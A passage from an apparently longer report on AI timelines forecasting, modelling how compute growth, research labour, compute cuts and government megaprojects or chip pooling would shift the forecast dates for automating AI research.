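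### How compute and labour feed research

The model divides the company's compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. As in the earlier models, effective compute *E* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *S*. Efficiency improves according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta} \times \text{research taste} \times X$$

Here *X* is experiment throughput, and *β* again measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as algorithms get better. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

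Experiment throughput depends on experiment compute and coding labour, both with diminishing returns. By default, the model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so ten times as much compute counts as only 4.5 times as much, and it raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5. It combines the two so that more of either helps less when the other is scarce. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks and its research taste improves, which speeds up further research.

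How tightly compute limits research is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90% interval for how fast research would go with unlimited coders, but no extra experiment compute, runs from 2 to 201 times the present rate. A company short of chips would gain little from automating its coding at the low end of that range, but could make up for a severe shortage at the high end.

### The compute series

The compute projection behind *AI 2027* came from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4× a year until December 2027. The world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25× a year, through 1.65× growth in production and 1.35× in efficiency, and the company's share of that stock would grow 1.5× a year. After 2027, a shortage of silicon wafer capacity would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25× a year. With the same efficiency gains, the computing power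 produced each year would then grow about 1.7×.

Dean's near-term figures have held up well. Dean forecast a world stock equivalent to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 16 million. Dean also projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend more than that, though not all of it on AI.

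The AI Futures Model projects slower compute growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the model's 33 parameters to eight and roughly matches its compute growth after 2030. In this simpler version, compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029. Annual growth then falls gradually from 2× in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058. The workforce doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year.

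On this path compute grows about 28-fold between 2030 and 2035, compared with 119-fold if growth of 2.6× a year continued. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that because it projects slower growth in compute and labour in later years, evidence that pushes the forecast later also spreads the probability over more years.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) tested how much the slowdown mattered. It found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and labour moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030, roughly six months to a year later.

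The near-term series may be too low. As of August 2026, the forecasters had not updated it since December, and one of them had since come to expect more capital spending. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5× in 2026, according to the estimate in the previous section.

### One or two years out of five

Comparing the model with its predecessor gives the best evidence of how much these inputs matter. The forecasters used the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than full coding automation. With median settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted this milestone for January 2027 and the new model predicted it for December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives approximate reasons for the five-year difference.

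| Change from the *AI 2027* model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Compute and human labour grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly the time horizon trend | About 1 year |

Lower spending accounts for less than one of the five years, because the second row also includes slower hiring. The third row leaves spending unchanged but makes it matter more, because a shortage of compute now slows research as well as training.

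The largest change was mainly a correction. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, so if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI speeds up research before the milestone, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate.

The shape of the time horizon trend can matter more than all the changes in compute and labour. The forecasters' median settings make each doubling of time horizon easier than the last. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, assumed a constant doubling rate instead, the forecast date for full coding automation moved from 2029 to 2034. METR found that the setting for this acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049, so it left time horizon out of the simpler model.

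METR's version has a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. When METR varied most of the settings, the date changed most with *β* and with how slowly better AI turns into more automation, while the division of research between labour and compute had little effect. But METR did not give the compute series a range, so the test doesn't show how a boom or slump would change the date. The next table gives a rough estimate, using METR's equations with the middle of each range and assuming that price-performance improves by 0.17 OOM a year.

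| Compute from 2026 | 99% automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| METR's series | Early 2033 |
| Grows 3.4× a year until 2029, then as in METR's series | Around the end of 2031 |
| Spending growth halves | Mid-2035 |
| Compute growth halves | Around 2040 |

Growth of 3.4× a year, the rate in *AI 2027*, brings the forecast date forward by a little over a year, which fits the forecasters' own estimate for the change in their series. Halving spending growth pushes the date back by about two and a half years. Changing METR's most influential settings has a comparable effect; raising *β* to 0.9, for example, moves METR's median to 2034.

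Halving the growth of compute itself delays the AI Futures Model's forecast by about seven years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, it would halve the growth of time horizon. In the AI Futures Model, automation supplies some of the missing research effort, but the remaining progress has to happen in the 2030s, when growth in compute and hiring has slowed further.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

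A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to simulate a company abruptly losing 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, automated researchers and training. In the median simulation, AI progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before full coding automation, progress becomes about five times slower. Research depends most on experiment compute later, when AI has made coding labour plentiful.

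The baseline is a company whose compute and labour stop growing at the time of the cut but don't fall. A stage of development that takes this company a year would therefore take about six years at a company that undergoes the cut. The delay would be longer relative to a company that kept adding chips.

The analysis needed a modified model because earlier ones handle a sudden funding cut badly. The Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the original AI Futures Model multiply all the training compute accumulated so far by the efficiency of current algorithms. This works well enough when both grow smoothly, but a cut reduces the compute a company adds each year without undoing the training it has already paid for.

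For example, a company might have accumulated 100 units of effective compute. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient, but its raw compute for this year is cut from 100 units to 10.

| Treatment of the cut | Effective compute after a year |
|---|---|
| Divide the accumulated compute by ten, then apply the new algorithms | 20 |
| Add this year's compute, then apply the new algorithms to everything | 220 |
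| Apply the new algorithms only to this year's compute | 120 |

With the method in the top row, the company ends up far behind where it started, as if it had lost its best model. The next row makes the opposite mistake, since it gives the company the benefit of retraining that it never paid for. The bottom row is the method the analysis used. In symbols, if *F* is the raw compute spent on training each year,

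$$\frac{dE}{dt} = F S$$

The rate of progress is then *FS/E*. It drops tenfold as soon as *F* does, then partly recovers because algorithms keep improving while the accumulated total grows slowly.

### Deriving the slowdown

Let *n* be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and *N* the factor by which it slows progress once the recovery is complete. With training compute frozen, effective compute grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency.

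Compare the two companies when they reach the same level of effective compute. The one with the cut has a tenth of the training compute and progresses *N* times more slowly, so its algorithms must be 10/*N* times as efficient as the other's. But better algorithms are harder to improve. That divides its rate of improvement by a further (10/*N*)^*β*, on top of the loss of research effort:

$$N = n\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \left(n \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

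If ideas never get harder to find, *β* is zero and progress slows only as much as research effort does. If they get harder extremely quickly, the company can't compensate with better algorithms and progress slows by the full factor of ten.

For example, take the default exponent of 0.65 and suppose that research effort depends almost entirely on experiment compute. A tenfold cut then reduces research effort by a factor of 10^0.65, or 4.5. With *β* at 0.5,

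$$N = \left(4.5 \times 10^{0.5}\right)^{1/1.5} \approx 5.8$$

This is close to the simulated median. METR considers values of *β* from 0.3 to 1 plausible, and across that range the slowdown varies only from 5.4 to 6.7. The effect of compute on research effort matters more. With an exponent of 0.45 and *β* at 0.5, progress slows by a factor of 4.3. The forecasters based their estimate of this effect on a poll of AI researchers, which is thin evidence for such a large cut. Their uncertainty about the current rate of software progress contributes most to the width of the interval.

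Halving research compute and then freezing it slows progress less than a tenfold cut does. Replacing the 10 in the formula with 2 and using the default exponent gives a slowdown factor of about 1.7.

The analysis probably understates the effect of the cut in one respect, because it treats AI development as one continuous training run. A new design sometimes requires training from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the compute. On the other hand, the analysis spreads the cut equally over training, experiments and automated researchers, and a company that could choose where to cut might do somewhat better.

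### A cut that lasts and a cut that ends

The sixfold slowdown applies only while compute stays down. If compute resumes its old growth rate right after the cut, the delay in the running example is at most 1.8 years, as in the opening section's case where algorithmic progress follows compute. With compute growth of 2.6× a year, the delay would be at most 2.4 years.

An ordinary crash in AI investment would look more like slower compute growth, and would be milder than a tenfold cut because chips already in use keep running. A 90% cut in one company's research compute is more likely if the company loses access to its data centres, or if a government restricts AI development. Estimating the effects of such restrictions was one reason for revising the model.

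The delay from a cut in compute also depends on when it happens. One reader of the analysis had used similar methods to model military strikes that destroyed 90% of the leading company's compute and damaged the chip supply chain. In the model, the strikes delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but by only six months if they came shortly before its training would have finished.

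### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasters' dates moved earlier during 2026. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

An August revision adopted the new treatment of training compute, which somewhat slowed progress after full coding automation. It also added two ways to estimate the compute needed for that milestone. One extrapolates coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers), and the other extrapolates the leading company's revenue. In the model, revenue is only a sign of how capable AI is and doesn't pay for more chips, so a surge in sales cannot start an investment boom.

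Since August the forecasters have also stated that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had not made this clear before, though some of them were already assuming it. The dates now leave out any government intervention to slow AI down. Compute growth still slows in the forecast, so the dates don't assume unlimited money. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely would expect later dates than the published ones.

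The largest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

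Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the twofold acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

Keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. None of these changes came from a new forecast of spending.

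### Does faster AI research make spending less important?

If AI speeds up research without needing more compute, changes in spending move the date less. In the running example, raising the total rate of progress 1.7-fold brings the milestone forward from 4.8 years away to 2.8. Halving spending growth then delays it by about four months, compared with 1.1 years without the speedup. If the faster progress still rises and falls in proportion to compute growth, halving spending growth adds 1.6 years.

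When the milestone is only one year away at the faster rate, halving spending growth delays it by six or seven weeks if the extra progress is independent of compute, and by about seven months if it is proportional to compute. The slowdown in the forecasters' compute series begins too late to affect a milestone in 2027.

So how much spending matters depends on what caused the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimated acceleration falls from about 2× to 1.4× when METR includes models from other companies, and factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

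However, research companies buy more than training compute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR did not rule out experiment compute as a cause. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to have done this.

Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which

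$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast and overall progress, which also includes growth in training compute, 1.24 times as fast. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that accounting for extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. A simple version of the calculation also gives a share below 50%. If labour and compute both rise above trend by the same factor, labour provides 55% of the extra software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

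The argument is plausible, but Tadepalli infers the rise in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and no public figures confirm it. AI still matters on this account, since Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. The argument also implies that a company unable to buy that compute would lose much of the acceleration.

The evidence that AI has a very large effect on labour is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli had shown that a sevenfold speed-up could explain progress becoming about 1.6 times as fast. But in Greenblatt's model, a company with that much help from AI would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models.

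OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, enough to raise the overall pace of progress by 10–12%, but expects the true figure to be a little higher. The survey covers a different company and compares current AI with an older AI rather than with no AI. Still, people seem less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked to name a multiple.

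Google DeepMind's progress is further evidence against a runaway lead. Its public models have nearly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its reported results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research already determined which company was ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. But its unreleased models may still be weaker.

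Anthropic's safety policy also separates AI's contribution from compute's. It sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress, which counts only if AI's own research plausibly caused it, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, Cotra's conclusion is less certain.

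AI research would still depend on chips even if AI contributed a lot to it. In the December version of the model, once AI had taken over research, improvements in research taste alone could produce accelerating progress without extra compute in 38% of simulations. In some of the others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence requires more compute. A slowdown in spending would matter far more in those cases, although it might not delay the superhuman AI researcher by much.

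## Government funding as a jump in spending

A forecaster can represent a government programme in these models by raising the GDP-share cap, adding a one-time jump in spending, or pooling chips that several companies already own. A programme of a given size could bring advanced AI many months closer or not at all, depending on which of these describes it.

### Cap, jump or pool

A higher cap has no effect until spending reaches the old one. The largest training run of 2026 cost around $1.5 billion, and a cap of 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion, 2.3 OOM more. In the running example, where a gap of 5 OOM closes at 1.05 OOM a year, spending rises by only 1.9 OOM before the milestone arrives, so a government that doubled the cap to 2% would not change the date.

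The cap matters more if private investors lose interest. Suppose companies would never pay more than 0.1% of GDP for one run, which puts the milestone 5.7 years away. If a government took over once companies reached that limit and paid up to 0.4%, the milestone would be 4.8 years away, as on the original trend.

A one-time jump in spending is a level shock. If the programme ends and spending returns to its old path before the milestone, the only gain is any lasting improvement in algorithms.

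Pooling enlarges the biggest run without adding to the world's compute. It works only once, and it helps less as the leading developer's share of the chips grows. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a ninth of the world's AI compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. If that was also the American share of compute, a project that pooled it all would have had nearly seven times as much as OpenAI. During 2026, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5×. If the American total grew 2.5×, in line with chip sales, the same project would now have less than four times as much as OpenAI. That would shrink the gain in the running example from nine or ten months to six or seven.

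### Megaprojects and the private boom

Forecasters usually compare a national AI project with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts peak annual spending on each at 0.4% of American GDP. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the Manhattan Project but 0.8% for Apollo, partly because it counts everything NASA spent. By the Service's figures, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, the peak year, which would put the whole agency's spending at only about 0.6% of GDP. At mid-2025 GDP, 0.4% is $122 billion a year and 0.8% is $244 billion.

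Funding for both programmes rose rapidly, peaked briefly and then fell rapidly, so a jump with an end date represents such a programme better than a permanently higher cap. Early budgets are a poor guide to the final cost. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of about $148 million, though that estimate covered only the first three years.

Private AI investment has already reached this scale. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI data centres and their equipment accounted for 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) uses a broader category, business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, which reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, compared with a normal 1.3%. The extra 1.2% of GDP is three times the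 Manhattan Project's peak share. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects average spending of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the American railway, electrification or telecoms booms took.

Rival companies divide that money among themselves and use much of the compute to serve customers. A government could instead concentrate its money on one developer. The table shows how much sooner the milestone would arrive in the running example if the programme grew along with private spending. In the middle column, the government money is added to Klein's extra 1.2% of GDP. In the last column, it all goes to a developer that already spends $50 billion a year on compute, roughly OpenAI's budget for 2026.

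| Extra public spending a year | Spread across the industry | Given to one developer |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (0.4% of GDP) | 1.4 months | 6 months |
| $244 billion (0.8% of GDP) | 2.5 months | 9 months |

These figures assume that companies don't cut their own spending in response. That was hardly a concern with the atomic bomb or the moon landing, since the government was the only customer. AI has private customers, and companies might let the state pay for data centres that they would otherwise have built themselves.

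### A national project in the United States

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large such a project could get. It assumed that the project would have ample political support and that the government would start it, consolidate private companies' chips and raise investment to a megaproject's share of GDP.

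One estimate starts from $244 billion a year for three years:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times \$244\text{bn} \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Hardware makes up 80% of the spending, and each year's chips perform 1.3 times as many operations per dollar as the previous year's. An Nvidia H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The final factor of 2 accounts for the use of less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

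The other estimate extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American companies. It gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's overall figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two estimates. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and Epoch AI puts it about two years ahead of trend.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI thinks the government could secure this much power. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first. New gas plants for the project might cost $8 billion, a small part of the budget.

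Extra money contributes little to the head start. The extrapolation of Nvidia's sales implies about $230 billion of spending a year, so the project would mostly buy chips that American companies would have bought anyway. Epoch AI estimates that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which accounts for about a year of the head start. The rest seems to come from using nearly all the pooled chips for a single run.

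The two-year figure also depends on the trend used for comparison. Epoch AI compared the project with its own earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year. More recently, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts growth at about 5× a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 3, the largest model when Epoch AI did the analysis, training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2028, only a year after the project would.

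A head start in compute brings the milestone forward by less than the length of the head start, because better algorithms would have closed part of the gap anyway. In the running example, a two-year head start at 4× growth a year is 1.2 OOM of compute and brings the milestone forward by about 14 months. A one-year head start at 5× growth brings it forward by eight months.

Chips have since arrived faster than Epoch AI assumed. By the rough figures above, the United States has the equivalent of about 30 million H100s at the end of 2026, a year earlier than Epoch AI assumed. A project that began now could therefore train a larger model than the one Epoch AI calculated, but private developers also have more chips.

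Epoch AI lists several reasons why its estimate might be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off the project's chip supply. Developers also test new methods at intermediate sizes before a very large training run, and these tests take time however much money is available. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

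### Pooling in China and Europe

In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Manuel reproduces with its footnotes, China's government begins to nationalise AI research around one leading company in mid-2026. The pooling project soon uses almost half of China's AI compute and receives over 80% of new chips, at a site beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. The rest of the compute runs services such as social-media recommendations or sits in small, scattered clusters. At first the participating companies share only ideas, because they are still finishing their own work.

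Dean's forecast, which supplied the numbers, keeps China's share of world compute at 12–13% throughout, but the compute China uses to develop advanced AI rises to 12% of the world total. Dean gives the starting point both as 2% of the world total and as 40% of China's compute, which would be about 5% of the world total. The gain is therefore between 2.3-fold and sixfold, or four to nine months in the running example. Chips of different makes and quality are also hard to connect, so pooling them provides less usable compute than their combined total.

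This gain applies to when China itself reaches the milestone. In the scenario, the leading American company still has twice the Chinese project's compute in early 2027, so pooling in China has little direct effect on when anyone first reaches it. Pooling could have an indirect effect if American companies or their government responded by spending more.

In August 2026, the scenario's forecasters judged that this part of the scenario had not happened. They said they weren't experts on China, but thought they would probably have heard if the government had consolidated the country's AI projects. China's actual policy is milder. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest Five-Year Plan that American export controls are pushing the government towards policies that get more out of the chips China has.

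Europe has much less computing power to pool. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less than the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

### A tenfold larger run

Suppose a state project increases the compute used in the largest training run tenfold, or by 1 OOM, after which the old growth rates resume. The milestone in the running example then arrives 1/1.05 years, or about 11 months, sooner. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old pace.

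If the project also has ten times as much experiment compute, algorithms improve faster for a while. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this eventually adds 0.95 OOM to algorithmic efficiency, so the time saved is

$$\frac{1 + 0.95}{1.05} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

The additional progress takes time to build up. With *β* at 0.5, algorithms gain 0.54 OOM in the first year and 0.84 within three. A milestone that was 4.8 years away therefore arrives about 21 months sooner, while one that was two years away arrives 16 months sooner.

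The next table repeats the calculation with other growth rates. The newer rates combine growth of 0.71 OOM a year in training compute with Ho's best guess of 1 OOM a year for algorithms. The last two rows use METR's time horizon and the response to compute that Whitfill and colleagues estimated.

| Basis for the conversion | Years saved, larger run only | Years saved, with matching experiment compute |
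|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Newer growth rates | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Time horizon doubles every 7 months | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Time horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Pooling compute could allow the larger training run, but not a matching increase in experiments. If developers use 40% of their compute for training, as Dean expected for 2026, a project with four times the leader's compute could do a run ten times as large by using all its chips. It would then have no chips left for experiments or customers for 100 days. At worst, algorithms would stop improving during that time, which would set progress back about seven weeks and reduce the gain to just under ten months.

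### What money cannot hurry

A government that orders more chips still has to wait for suppliers to make them. Dean expected chip production to grow by only 1.65× a year through 2027, limited by high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. Factories for both could roughly double their raw capacity each year, but newer chips are harder to make. If a government doubled the money spent on chips in a year when suppliers could deliver only 20% more, the average price would rise by two thirds.

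One commenter on Bio Anchors suggested that a government could press Nvidia to sell its chips near cost. The commenter estimated that this could make chips 22 times cheaper, based on a comparison between the H100 and a gaming card whose processor is a similar size. The comparison leaves out the more expensive memory and packaging in AI chips. A lower price also wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so the project would save money without getting a larger training run.

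Electricity supply is also slow to expand. According to Epoch AI, power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build, and AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. A national project would therefore compete with private companies for power unless it took over their data centres.

Governments directly control some causes of delay. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that they shorten approvals, reform the queue for grid connections and encourage production of scarce electrical equipment. These changes could raise the growth rate of spending for every developer. If they raised it by 0.1 OOM a year, the milestone in the running example would arrive five months sooner, nearly the same speedup as giving one developer $122 billion a year.

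### Public money in 2025 and 2026

Actual public programmes are far smaller than the megaprojects. The main American one is the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Even if they spent all of it in one year, the spending as a share of GDP would be about a twenty-fourth of the Manhattan Project's peak.

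The mission also divides its money among many small projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year, including twelve larger "Phase II" projects chosen in October. Those twelve share $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. A further $96 million goes to early-career researchers. This spending may well benefit science, but forecasters should not count it as a budget for training a frontier model.

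The Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more funding, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. He also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission, Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If his office is diverting funds, some of the $5 billion is not new money.

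CSET (2025) reported that the Energy Department is also building nine supercomputers with a mix of public and private funding. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip has the computing power of two and a half H100s, Solstice's total would equal only about 1.6% of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project, is privately funded, although President Trump presented it at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, as Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard* recounts. Companies' investment totals already include their spending on it, so a forecaster who added Stargate as a state programme would count that spending twice.

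Senior American officials have reportedly discussed buying stakes in the major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Such purchases would pay for more chips only if the companies issued new shares and spent the proceeds on compute. Sam Altman has floated the idea of OpenAI giving shares to the government, which would bring the company no money.
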